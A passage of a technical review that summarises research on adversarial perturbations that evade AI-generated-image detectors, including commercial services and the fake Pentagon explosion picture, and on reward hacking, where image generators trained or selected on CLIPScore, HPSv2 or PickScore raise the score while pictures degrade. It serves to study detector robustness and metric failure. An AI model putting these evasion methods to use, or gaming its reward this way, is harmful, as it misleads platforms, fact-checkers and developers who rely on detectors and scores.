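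Mavali and colleagues simulated social media processing with two levels of degradation that earlier researchers had designed. They didn't upload images to real platforms, because the terms of service generally forbid such tests and a platform can change its compression at any time. Medium degradation, which they consider closer to ordinary processing, shrinks the image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50 out of 100. Heavy degradation, which represents aggressive compression or repeated sharing, blurs the image, halves its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds random noise. The noise typically changes a pixel value by about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, roughly three times the limit of 8 that they set for their own perturbations.

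### Damage from degradation alone

Image degradation weakens detectors even without an attack. Mavali and colleagues report that the four detectors' mean AUROC fell from 87.5% on clean images to 80.1% after medium degradation and 66.6% after heavy degradation. At a 5% false positive rate, the average share of generated images the detectors caught fell from 60% to 35%.

The detectors behind these averages differed widely. After heavy degradation, UnivFD fell only from 91.4 to 89.7, while the ConvNeXt version of DRCT fell from 85.6 to 46.8, slightly worse than guessing, and Corvi's detector fell from 85.4 to 55.9. This fits De Rosa and colleagues' finding that convolutional detectors generally rely more on fine detail, which blurring and shrinking remove.

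Mavali and colleagues conclude that CLIP-based detectors withstand degradation better than convolutional ones, but their figures support this only for heavy degradation. After medium degradation, the CLIP version of DRCT lost 14.5 points, more than either convolutional detector. Of the four detectors, UnivFD is the only one a platform could run on recompressed images without losing much performance.

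### Attacks after degradation

Mavali and colleagues used five types of attack, all limited to changes of 8/255 and without access to the target's weights. One attack computed a perturbation on a single other detector, and another used the other three together. The "diverse input" attack also used the other three, but randomly transformed the image during the computation, for example by resizing it. The universal attack computed a single perturbation designed to work on many images. The query attack used only the target's outputs for a limited number of trial images. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four detectors.

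| Images | No degradation | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| One surrogate | 48.8 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Three surrogates | 0.1 | 16.4 | 50.0 |
| Diverse input | 0.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |
| Universal | 7.6 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| Query | 73.8 | 65.7 | 57.1 |

The objection about compression is partly right. Medium degradation removes much of the universal attack's effect, raising the AUROC from 7.6 to 41.0, but it barely helps against the diverse-input attack. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the diverse-input attack still works because its perturbations were computed with resizing, which favours changes that work at several sizes over changes that depend on exact pixel positions.

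An attack's effect is the difference between the attacked score and the unperturbed score in the same column. Heavy degradation pulls nearly all scores towards 50, because the detectors lose information about all images, attacked or not. The query attack contributes less under heavy degradation, although the attacked score falls from 73.8 to 57.1, because the unperturbed score falls even more.

Tests with ordinary compression are not enough to show that a detector is ready for social media, because they don't measure its resistance to attacks. UnivFD scored 89.5 under medium degradation alone, the best of the four detectors, but only 6.0 when the diverse-input attack was added.

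The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's main table and appendix don't always match. In the appendix, which breaks the results down by image collection, the values for the diverse-input attack average 2.0 without degradation, 8.7 after medium degradation and 43.5 after heavy degradation. For Corvi's detector under the three-surrogate attack, the main table gives an AUROC of 0.0, while the appendix values average 50.3. The higher figure looks more plausible, since each of the three surrogates alone left that detector at 60.9 or above. With either set of figures, the detectors are useless after medium degradation. After heavy degradation, the attack's own contribution could be anywhere from 23 to 38 points.

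As in RAID, these tests perturbed both real and generated images. If only the generated images were perturbed, the mean AUROC would be about 25 after medium degradation and 47 after heavy degradation, by the same rough bell-curve estimate used for RAID. After a typical upload, the detectors would still usually rate a perturbed fake as less likely to be generated than a real photograph.

RAID's perturbations are more fragile, because Eddoubi and colleagues didn't design them to survive processing. At 16/255, the three CLIP-based detectors lost between 86.5 and 97.6% of their AUROC to perturbations computed on the other detectors. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced those losses to between 45.2 and 67.2%, but it helped most of the convolutional detectors only a little. At 8/255, compression cut UnivFD's loss from 75.3% to 21.4%. So compression can substantially weaken small perturbations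 if the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

Making an attack survive compression lowers image quality. Of the five attacks, the diverse-input attack altered images most visibly, with an average SSIM of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the plain three-surrogate attack. Larger budgets damaged the images further without a matching gain in success.

### Tests on commercial detectors

For the test on Hive, Mavali and colleagues took 100 images each from Synthbuster and Chameleon and computed diverse-input perturbations on all four public detectors. They submitted the images through Hive's free web page, whose limits on use kept the sample small. These are the averages over the two collections, in percent:

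| Measure | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.9 | 86.8 | 76.6 |
| Accuracy | 95.5 | 79.5 | 70.4 |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | 99 | 62 | 30 |

Hive was far more accurate than any of the public detectors on unperturbed images, and it was also much more robust to attack. Its AUROC under attack was still 76.6, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, it went from catching almost every generated image to catching fewer than a third.

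That 30% is a rough figure. If half of each set was real, 5% of the real photographs is only two or three images, so a few unusually high scores determine the threshold. The test also didn't include degraded images, so it doesn't show how Hive would do on images that were both perturbed and recompressed. The effect is not in doubt, since Hive's staff confirmed the results after the researchers reported them.

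Mavali and colleagues also counted each kind of error at Hive's recommended score threshold of 0.9. On Chameleon at 8/255, Hive labelled about 31% of real photographs as AI-generated and missed 18% of the generated images. At 4/255, it flagged 18% of real photographs and missed 28% of generated images. The researchers suspect that a strong perturbation can look like a trace of AI generation. De Rosa and colleagues had also seen strong perturbations make detectors reject real photographs.

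Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by circulating a perturbed copy that a detector wrongly flags as fake, then citing the detector's result.

Eddoubi and colleagues ran a smaller test on Hive and Sightengine, another commercial service. They used 50 real images and 50 generated ones, and submitted each generated image with and without a perturbation. Both services classified all 50 real images correctly. Sightengine detected 33 of the unperturbed generated images and none of the perturbed ones. Hive detected 30 of the unperturbed images and 22 of the perturbed ones.

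Sightengine's drop in detections is too large to be chance, but Hive's drop of eight images is modest. Even before perturbation, Hive caught only 60% of RAID's generated images, though it had been nearly perfect on the pictures that Mavali and colleagues submitted. RAID's small, recompressed crops are probably harder to judge. A vendor's accuracy on clean, full-size pictures is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the images a platform receives.

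Eddoubi and colleagues also tested a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread online in 2023 and briefly moved the stock market. Sightengine rated the original picture fake with 70% confidence, but rated it real with 91% confidence after the team added a perturbation computed on Corvi's detector.

### A million uploads

Suppose a platform receives a million images and a tenth of them are AI-generated. A detector with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 45,000 of the 900,000 real images. If it also catches 99% of the generated images, or 99,000, about 69% of its flags are correct. If it catches only 30%, or 30,000, then 40% of its flags are correct, and the number of generated images it misses rises from 1,000 to 70,000.

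Even without an attack, the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common generated images are. If 1% of a million uploads were generated, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the real images would produce 9,900 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so five flags in six would be mistakes.

The drop to 30% exaggerates what would happen on a real platform. Mavali and colleagues also perturbed the real photographs, and the 30% figure applies to a threshold that flags 5% of them. A platform would set a fixed threshold using ordinary uploads, and forgers would perturb only their fakes. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, Hive would then catch about 69% of perturbed fakes at a 5% false positive rate, and about 61% of its flags would be correct.

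Most people who post AI-generated pictures also have no reason to perturb them. If a tenth of the 100,000 generated images were perturbed, overall detection would fall only from 99% to 96%, but about 3,100 of those 10,000 perturbed images would pass undetected instead of 100. Since perturbing an image takes some effort, they would probably include many of the pictures the platform most wanted to catch.

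### How platforms use detection

The large platforms use other signals alongside pixel-based detectors. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling AI-made posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in May 2024. It applied a label when the uploader disclosed the use of AI or when its systems found an industry-standard indicator, a mark that the AI tool leaves in the file. During 29 days in October 2024, people saw the label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

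An accurate indicator can still produce a misleading label. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied, reports that the original label, "Made with AI", also appeared on content with only minor AI edits. This surprised many creators, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Detector benchmarks avoid this problem by classifying every image as "real" or "generated", but many photographs now fall in between.

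Mistakes have since become more harmful to creators. Meta previously required labels on realistic AI-made video and audio but not on images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta extended the requirement to realistic images on Instagram and Facebook. If Meta detects AI content that lacks a required label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can then add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule are no longer recommended to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and minor edits are exempt.

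Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that stricter enforcement could bring more false positives. Indicators can't catch people who remove them, so Instagram probably has to judge the content itself, at least partly, to catch deliberate concealment. The tests on degraded images would then matter to honest users too, because a detector that is less accurate on recompressed files will misjudge some genuine photographs.

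YouTube gives its detector less power. The company announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that from May 2026 it would automatically label videos in which its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, if the creator hasn't disclosed it. Creators who disagree can change the label unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries metadata in C2PA (a standard for signed records of a file's origin) showing that AI generated it entirely. The label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

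YouTube thus treats a record of origin as conclusive and its detector's result as provisional, so creators can correct it. This limits the harm that false positives do to honest creators, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

### Provenance marks and the European rules

European regulators have also prioritized records of origin over pixel-based detection. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission published in June.

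*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single kind of mark is good enough for most online content. Companies that sign the code must generally mark images with both digitally signed metadata, which records the image's origin and makes tampering evident, and an imperceptible watermark in the pixels, which is harder to separate from the picture than metadata is. They must also offer a tool that checks for these marks, normally free of charge.

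Detectors like UnivFD belong to a third category, forensic detection, which looks for traces that a generator leaves unintentionally. The code makes it optional, as a fallback for images that have lost their marks. Its drafters explain that such methods "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements, which include reliability and robustness. Companies that offer forensic detection may restrict the results to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. They must also tell users, as far as technically possible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection. This is useful because a valid signature is a very different kind of evidence from a classifier's score of 0.9.

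Restricting access also makes it harder for an attacker to study a detector by sending it trial images. The query attack was the weakest of the five that Mavali and colleagues tried on undegraded images, but they limited its attempts. The drafters recognised the same danger for tools that read marks, and require companies to protect access where unlimited use could compromise the marking.

Watermark detectors also make mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's detector for SynthID, its invisible watermark, had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

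Metadata can disappear when a website processes a file, and the code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve it. Mavali and colleagues add that marking works only if everyone involved cooperates, while a forger can use a custom generator or remove the marks. For images from such forgers, a forensic detector may be the only automated check left, and forgers have the most reason to perturb their images to evade it.

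## CLIPScore as a measure of image generators

Filters and detectors judge one picture at a time, while developers usually average CLIPScore over thousands. They generate pictures from captions, score each picture against its caption, and compare the average with that of another image generator. The comparison can mislead even without an attacker, because developers also use CLIPScore and metrics derived from it to select pictures and train generators.

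### From grading captions to ranking generators

Papers on image generators often omit CLIPScore's factor of 2.5 and report either the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, which is about 0.3 for a good match, or 100 times that value.

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with expert ratings of captions. They also tested it on 250 private photos that had never been online, so CLIP could not have memorised them. Two programs captioned each photo, and in 86% of cases CLIPScore picked the caption that most of the three human judges preferred. The judges agreed with each other 93% of the time, and always picking the shorter caption would have matched the majority's choice 72% of the time.

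CLIPScore was much better at detecting a wrong caption than at ranking two correct ones. When people had written both captions and one belonged to a different picture, CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, its ranking matched the majority preference only 56.5% of the time, and several older metrics did better. It also did poorly on news photographs (65%, against 93% for the best older metric), where a good caption often contains facts that the picture doesn't show.

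Ranking generators reverses this task, since the text stays the same while the pictures vary. The pictures are also synthetic, whereas Hessel and colleagues tested photographs and some clip art, so their results don't establish that the score can rank generated pictures.

An early warning came from *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), which used the average CLIP cosine to compare two ways of making a diffusion model follow a text. CLIP guidance nudges the picture at each step in the direction that raises its cosine with the text. Classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP, compares what the model would draw with and without the text and exaggerates the difference. At a given level of realism, as measured by a standard statistic, CLIP guidance achieved much higher CLIP scores.

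Human raters disagreed with the metric. The ratings that Nichol and colleagues calculated from the raters' choices imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for fit to the caption. By the same calculation, people would prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance 69% of the time for fit to the caption, so the improvement was real but the metric exaggerated it.

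Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring. The scoring model was OpenAI's public CLIP, while the guidance came from a separate CLIP that the team had trained on noisy images. If they were right, adversarial examples found with one CLIP also fooled the other, as in a transfer attack.

### Why the score can rise while the picture stays the same

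*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) used CLIP to steer BigGAN, a GAN that turns a list of numbers into a picture. It adjusted those numbers to raise the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and a text. When it started from a picture of a dog and optimised for "A photo of a cat", the score rose but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. This happened even though the method could only produce pictures that BigGAN can generate, which might seem safer than changing pixels directly.

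At each step, the optimiser makes the change that raises the score fastest. Turning a dog into a cat requires passing through many in-between animals, some of which may score no better than the dog. Slight changes across the whole picture raise the score immediately because their small effects add up, as they do in a pixel perturbation. The optimiser therefore reaches a high score close to its starting point.

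Liu and colleagues replaced the score with an average over randomly altered copies of the picture:

AugCLIP(x, t) = average of cos(φ(x′), ψ(t)) over random alterations x′ of x.

The alterations shift the colours, move or resize the picture, or cut a piece out of it. A real cat still looks like a cat after any of these, while a finely tuned pattern may stop working. Starting from the same dog, the optimiser now produced a white cat, and the plain CLIP score rose by about as much as before.

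Averaging the score over altered copies of an image reduces the false gains but doesn't remove them. Suppose the score's gradients on 50 copies had equal sizes and unrelated signs. A perturbation computed on all 50 would keep about 11% of its usual effect on each, which is still about 44 times the effect of random noise by the earlier calculation for CLIP-sized inputs. Real copies resemble each other, so the perturbation would probably keep more. The diverse-input attack, which best survived simulated social media uploads, also computed its perturbation on altered copies. Liu and colleagues showed that AugCLIP resists a one-step attack, but that is a weak test.

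### When noise scores as well as a good edit

In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) measured how far a small perturbation can distort a comparison. They used a benchmark for image editors that pairs each photograph with a text describing the desired result. Against this text, they scored the output of Imagic (a strong editor), the unedited photograph, and pure noise. They then perturbed the images by at most 2/255, lowering the scores of Imagic's pictures and raising the others. The table gives average cosines for ordinary CLIP and for CLIP-JEM, their retrained version.

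| Images | CLIP | CLIP, perturbed | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edits | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Ordinary CLIP ranks the unperturbed images correctly, but noise scores two-thirds as high as a good edit, and a good edit scores only 0.029 higher than an unedited photograph. The perturbations change the scores by 0.08 to 0.10. A perturbed, unedited photograph therefore scores much higher than Imagic's pictures, whether or not those are also perturbed. Perturbed noise ties with Imagic's unperturbed pictures and scores well above the perturbed ones.

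Ganz and Elad trained CLIP-JEM's image network with two objectives and left the text network unchanged. The first was adversarial training, in which they perturbed real photographs to weaken the match with their captions and trained the network to keep the match strong. The second was meant to prevent false high scores. They optimised a picture, starting from noise, to score well for a caption, then trained the network to score that picture below the real photograph.

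CLIP-JEM's scores moved by less than 0.007 under attack, and the ranking did not change. But Imagic's lead over unedited photographs shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0085, a loss of nearly 60%. If the shifts grew in proportion to the perturbation budget, the ranking would reverse at about 3.4/255, well below the 8/255 common in other tests. Because these scores are averages, the ranking may already have reversed for some individual pairs.

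CLIP-JEM is also more sensitive than ordinary CLIP to visible damage. When Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's pictures with noise, ordinary CLIP gave the noisier versions higher scores until noise made up about 45% of the mixture. (The printed formula swaps the shares of picture and noise, but the description only makes sense this way.) CLIP-JEM's scores fell steadily as the noise increased.

Another of Ganz and Elad's experiments shows the same problem in whole systems. CLIP-JEM can also generate pictures, by optimising noise to match a text. They compared several versions with established generators, using ordinary CLIP's cosine and FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). The version built on the same type of CLIP as the metric got the highest CLIP score in the table, 34.5 on the scale of 100, but its FID of 68.3 was among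 the worst. NÜWA, a conventional generator, had nearly the same CLIP score, 34.3, and an FID of 12.9.

### Images built to fool the score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, set out to produce false high scores. They optimised a single picture to match the titles and artists of ten famous artworks at once, and reported an average rise of 42.7%. This is probably a rise in percentage points. They put the average cosine for good versions of the picture at about 0.66, so a relative rise of 42.7% would mean it started at 0.46, which is higher than almost any ordinary picture reaches. On sets of 25 to 100 ImageNet categories, the average rise was 27.3%.

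Chen and colleagues also noticed that converting these pictures to greyscale lowered their scores by an average of 63.2%, against 8.5% for the originals, whose subjects are still recognisable without colour. The optimisation evidently relies on fine differences between the colour channels, which greyscale conversion merges into one.

They built a detector on this difference. It scores each picture in colour and in grey, and flags the picture if the drop in score is large both in absolute terms and as a share of the original score. It reached 91% on 50 pictures from each of 25 ImageNet categories, plus a tampered copy of each picture. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and precision in another.

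The test is weak evidence of how well the detector would work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues seem to have tuned both thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure success. The test pictures also came from one attack that pushes scores extremely high, and a simpler rule might catch those. Ordinary pictures rarely score above 0.4, so a platform could treat a score of 0.66 as suspicious. A careful attacker would stop at a believable 0.35, and Chen and colleagues admit that their method is hard to validate when fooling images and originals have similar scores.

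An attacker who knew about the detector could also optimise the picture so that its grey copy scored well. Chen and colleagues argue that this would make a high score harder to reach, which is plausible, but they don't report trying it. The detector could also wrongly flag ordinary pictures whose captions mention colour. A photograph of a red car matches "a red car" much less well when it is turned grey. ImageNet's categories mostly name objects rather than colours, so a test on ImageNet would probably miss most of these errors.

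### Selection without an attacker

Few people have a reason to perturb images just to raise a CLIPScore, except perhaps to cheat on a leaderboard. Far more developers generate several images per prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This also favours images whose scores are too high, but the effect is much weaker than that of perturbing an image.

*FewStepRL* (2026) reports that the cosine had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 among pictures that one generator made for the same prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 pictures will score about 0.025 above average. The perturbations in Ganz and Elad's test raised the scores of unedited photographs by 0.08, or eight of these standard deviations. Under the same assumption, random sampling would produce a score that far above average about once in 10¹⁵ pictures. The two experiments used different images and probably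 different versions of CLIP, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Mild selection by CLIP score can make generated images fit their captions better. Nichol and colleagues asked people to compare images from GLIDE and OpenAI's earlier generator, DALL-E. The raters, who did not see the CLIP scores, thought GLIDE's images fitted the caption better 83% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers used CLIP to pick the best of DALL-E's attempts, so the selection had improved the fit as people judged it. GLIDE's advantage in realism hardly changed.

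The problem returns with stronger selection. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) used CLIP to search among many candidate pictures and found that the search drifted towards CLIP's own biases, an effect it calls "verifier hacking". A good average correlation with human ratings doesn't rule this out, because a metric can be right about most pictures but wrong about the highest-scoring ones. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that quality may improve, level off or decline as optimisation gets stronger, depending on how good the highest-scoring pictures are.

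### Training a generator on the score

Training goes further than selection because it changes what the generator draws. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Each picture then gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r is its reward. The training software makes pictures with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely.

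Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the scores are close together. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a picture that scores 0.30 in a group averaging 0.29 gets the same push as a picture far above the average of a more varied group. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes to this amplification much of the damage it observed with HPSv2, a version of CLIP retrained on people's choices between pictures. The HPSv2 score rose throughout training, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 into garish, oversaturated colours. *AR-GRPO* (2025) tries to limit such effects by rounding CLIP and HPSv2 scores to three levels, so that most tiny improvements don't raise the reward.

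*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) trained SD-Turbo, a fast generator, on different rewards and scored each result with five metrics. PickScore is another version of CLIP retrained on human choices, and the aesthetic score comes from a small network that runs on CLIP features. ImageReward uses a different image-text model, BLIP.

| Trained on | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
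|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26.47 | 21.88 | 35.80 | 6.054 | 5.75 |
| CLIP | 28.62 | 21.04 | 36.82 | 5.491 | 3.31 |
| PickScore | 26.28 | 23.40 | 35.24 | 6.390 | 10.09 |
| ImageReward | 23.98 | 21.54 | 32.56 | 6.314 | 16.25 |
| CLIP and PickScore | 28.60 | 23.01 | 37.36 | 6.328 | 10.08 |

Training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score and lowered three of the other four metrics. The fourth, HPSv2, also rose, but it is a retrained CLIP, so its rise is not independent confirmation. Training on CLIP and PickScore together raised all five and kept almost all of the gain in CLIP score. Training on a mixture can therefore remove much of the damage, at least as measured by automatic metrics.

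CLIPScore can fall even when it is part of a mixture of training rewards. *FewStepRL* trained on an equally weighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. In all five of its standard runs with group advantages, CLIPScore ended below its starting value of 0.2886. CLIPScore varies so little among pictures for the same prompt that the other rewards determined which pictures counted as good. CLIPScore rose to 0.3217 and 0.3172 in two runs that followed the rewards' gradients directly.

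Optimising for CLIPScore doesn't always give bad results. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimised pictures for it with three generators. Its method also got the best results on VQAScore, a metric that uses a vision-language model and wasn't part of the optimisation, and it stayed competitive on other metrics. This is good evidence that the pictures really fit their prompts better, though people's ratings would be more convincing.

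### How far scores and people disagree

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, a standard method, and the average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82. But twelve expert raters compared pictures for 100 prompts and judged the trained model's image quality to be worse than the original's.

The team then trained a second model with its own method, which keeps updating the reward model to distinguish generated pictures from high-quality reference pictures. The second model's PickScore was 22.78, against 22.82 for the first, but raters preferred its image quality 70% of the time. A third model, whose reward was based on DINOv2, scored only 21.90. Raters preferred its image quality to the first model's in 93.5% of comparisons, so PickScore had ranked these two models in the opposite order from the raters.

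Mao and colleagues were testing their own method, which had an advantage because it learned from reference pictures made by a stronger generator. That makes the comparison less useful for choosing a training method. The result still counts against PickScore, which scored the finished pictures and rated the worse set higher.

A common remedy is to penalise the generator for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and kept an eighth of the gain it made without the penalty. Mao and colleagues found the penalty hard to set, because one strong enough to prevent the damage also prevents most of the learning.

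Some of the disagreement arises because these metrics often fail to penalize structural faults. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt. One picture in each pair had an obvious fault, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. HPS, the family that includes HPSv2, scored the picture without the fault higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance. The aesthetic score did so in only 42%. Training an image generator on a metric that doesn't penalize such faults won't discourage them.

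The same study shows that training on HPS can improve a generator even when over-optimisation keeps it well short of what it could have been. A small generator trained on HPS scored higher for realism, consistency with the prompt and aesthetics on a separate benchmark, WISE. Its realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452. When Hong and colleagues added a reward for avoiding structural faults, realism rose further, to 0.576, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

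### Metrics based on vision-language models

Developers still use plain CLIP. For example, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP's cosine similarity as one of five rewards. But CLIP predicts poorly which of two pictures people will prefer. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), it matched human choices 57.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for PickScore and 65.7% for HPSv2. On several other tests of visual understanding, all three scored close to 50%.

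Many newer metrics use vision-language models. VQAScore is the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the text says. Davidsonian Scene Graph splits the prompt into separate questions, so a missing object lowers the score even if the picture looks right overall. VIEScore uses a general-purpose model to grade the picture without further training. UnifiedReward and HPSv3 use models trained to give scores.

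These metrics resist over-optimisation better, but not indefinitely. In *Pref-GRPO*'s experiments, UnifiedReward failed later than HPSv2, with pictures drifting towards an unnaturally dark style. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less reward hacking than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2 under the same training settings. *HPSv3++* (2026) trained the same generator on HPSv3 and on its successor, HPSv3++, and 12 annotators preferred the pictures from the successor in 77.5% of comparisons. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared a reward built on a diffusion model with one built on a vision-language model. Long training with either reward degraded the pictures, which showed stiff, front-facing faces and a growing number of invented details.

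Vision-language models can also miss structural faults. On the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues collected, UnifiedReward scored the sound picture higher 86 times, the faulty one higher 24 times, and both equally 92 times. It was right on 78% of the pairs it scored unequally, but nearly half the faults made no difference to its score. The team also used software to refine the instructions to a vision-language model until it could detect such faults, and the resulting metric reached 80%.

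These experiments test what training does to a metric. They don't test computed pixel perturbations, for which the closest evidence comes from safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 Vision bases its verdict on the probability of a word, much as VQAScore does, and small image perturbations made it classify most harmful prompts as safe. There is no obvious reason for VQAScore to be much more robust against an attacker with access to the model's weights.

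### Where a cheap average is good enough

CLIPScore's main advantage is that it takes little compute. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) measured 14 milliseconds per picture and 1.6 gigabytes of memory for CLIPScore, compared with nearly 800 milliseconds per picture for a vision-language model. At those speeds, scoring 30,000 pictures, a common number for comparing generators, would take seven minutes with CLIPScore and more than six and a half hours with the larger model.

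Its low accuracy on single pairs also matters less in a large average. Suppose people prefer generator A's picture to generator B's for 70% of prompts, and CLIP agrees with them 57.1% of the time whichever picture is better. CLIP will then favour A on

0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0.429 ≈ 52.8% of prompts.

That is barely more than half, but A comes out ahead about 96% of the time over 1,000 prompts, and practically always over 30,000. A developer can reliably check this way, in minutes, whether a new version of a generator has stopped following its prompts.

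The calculation assumes that CLIP's errors are unrelated to which generator made the picture. That is a reasonable approximation for two similar generators if nobody has trained them on CLIP or used it to select their outputs. It fails if one of them has learned to produce pictures that CLIP scores too highly, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. In *FewStepRL*, scores across all prompts had a standard deviation of roughly 0.04, so the random error in an average over 30,000 pictures would be about 0.0002. Training on the reward gradients moved the average by about 0.03, but a developer can't tell from the average alone how much of that came from better pictures.

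## CLIPScore as a filter for training data

Builders of large image datasets use the cosine similarity behind CLIPScore to select web images for training. They collect images with the text that web pages attach to them, compute the similarity of each pair, and discard the pairs below a cutoff. CLIP's scoring errors may lead developers to choose the wrong generator in an evaluation, but in a filter they affect the training data itself.

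### Cutoffs and dataset sizes

Most of the captions are alt text, which a web page stores with an image for screen readers. Much of it describes the image badly or not at all, and site owners often write it to improve their search rankings. Dataset builders therefore need some filter, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of CLIP filtering.

To build its largest dataset, LAION-5B, LAION filtered 50 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 5.85 billion. The English part, LAION-2B, contains 2.3 billion pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.28, computed with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. The older LAION-400M used a cutoff of 0.3.

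*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) turned filtering into a benchmark. Every participant filters the same pool of pairs, then trains the same type of CLIP model with the same amount of compute, so differences in the results come from the data. The largest pool, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion pairs. Keeping the 30% with the highest cosines leaves 3.8 billion. The cutoff for this is 0.243 with ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP version, and 0.281 with ViT-B/32, so a cutoff means little without the CLIP version. The released dataset, DataComp-1B, keeps the 1.4 billion of these pairs that also have an English caption and an image similar to those in ImageNet.

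CLIP filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool to 76.4%, and training on DataComp-1B raised it to 79.2%. With a pool a hundredth of the size, CLIP filtering raised accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the improvement comes from which pairs the filter keeps.

### Images that contain their own captions

CLIP recognizes text in images, and a book cover's caption is usually the book's title, so the pair gets a high score whatever else the cover shows. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images from LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of them. In 61% of the images with writing, at least one word also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the image exactly, or about 30% counting near matches, which allow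 for the software sometimes misspelling words.

To measure how much the writing affected the score, the team painted over it and computed the cosine again. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas shaped like the writing in other images, the average fell only to 0.326, so the missing words account for most of the drop. The average margin above LAION-2B's cutoff shrank from 0.056 to 0.017. These results may overstate the effect in unfiltered web data, because the images had all passed the cutoff with their writing in place.

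The team then trained small CLIP models on sets of three million image-caption pairs, which they chose by how much the cosine similarity fell when the writing was removed from the image.

| Fall in cosine without the writing | Average cosine of the pairs | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the cosine rises) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
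| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

Models trained on the sets with the highest CLIP scores performed worst, so a dataset builder who responded to poor data by raising the cutoff could make this problem worse.

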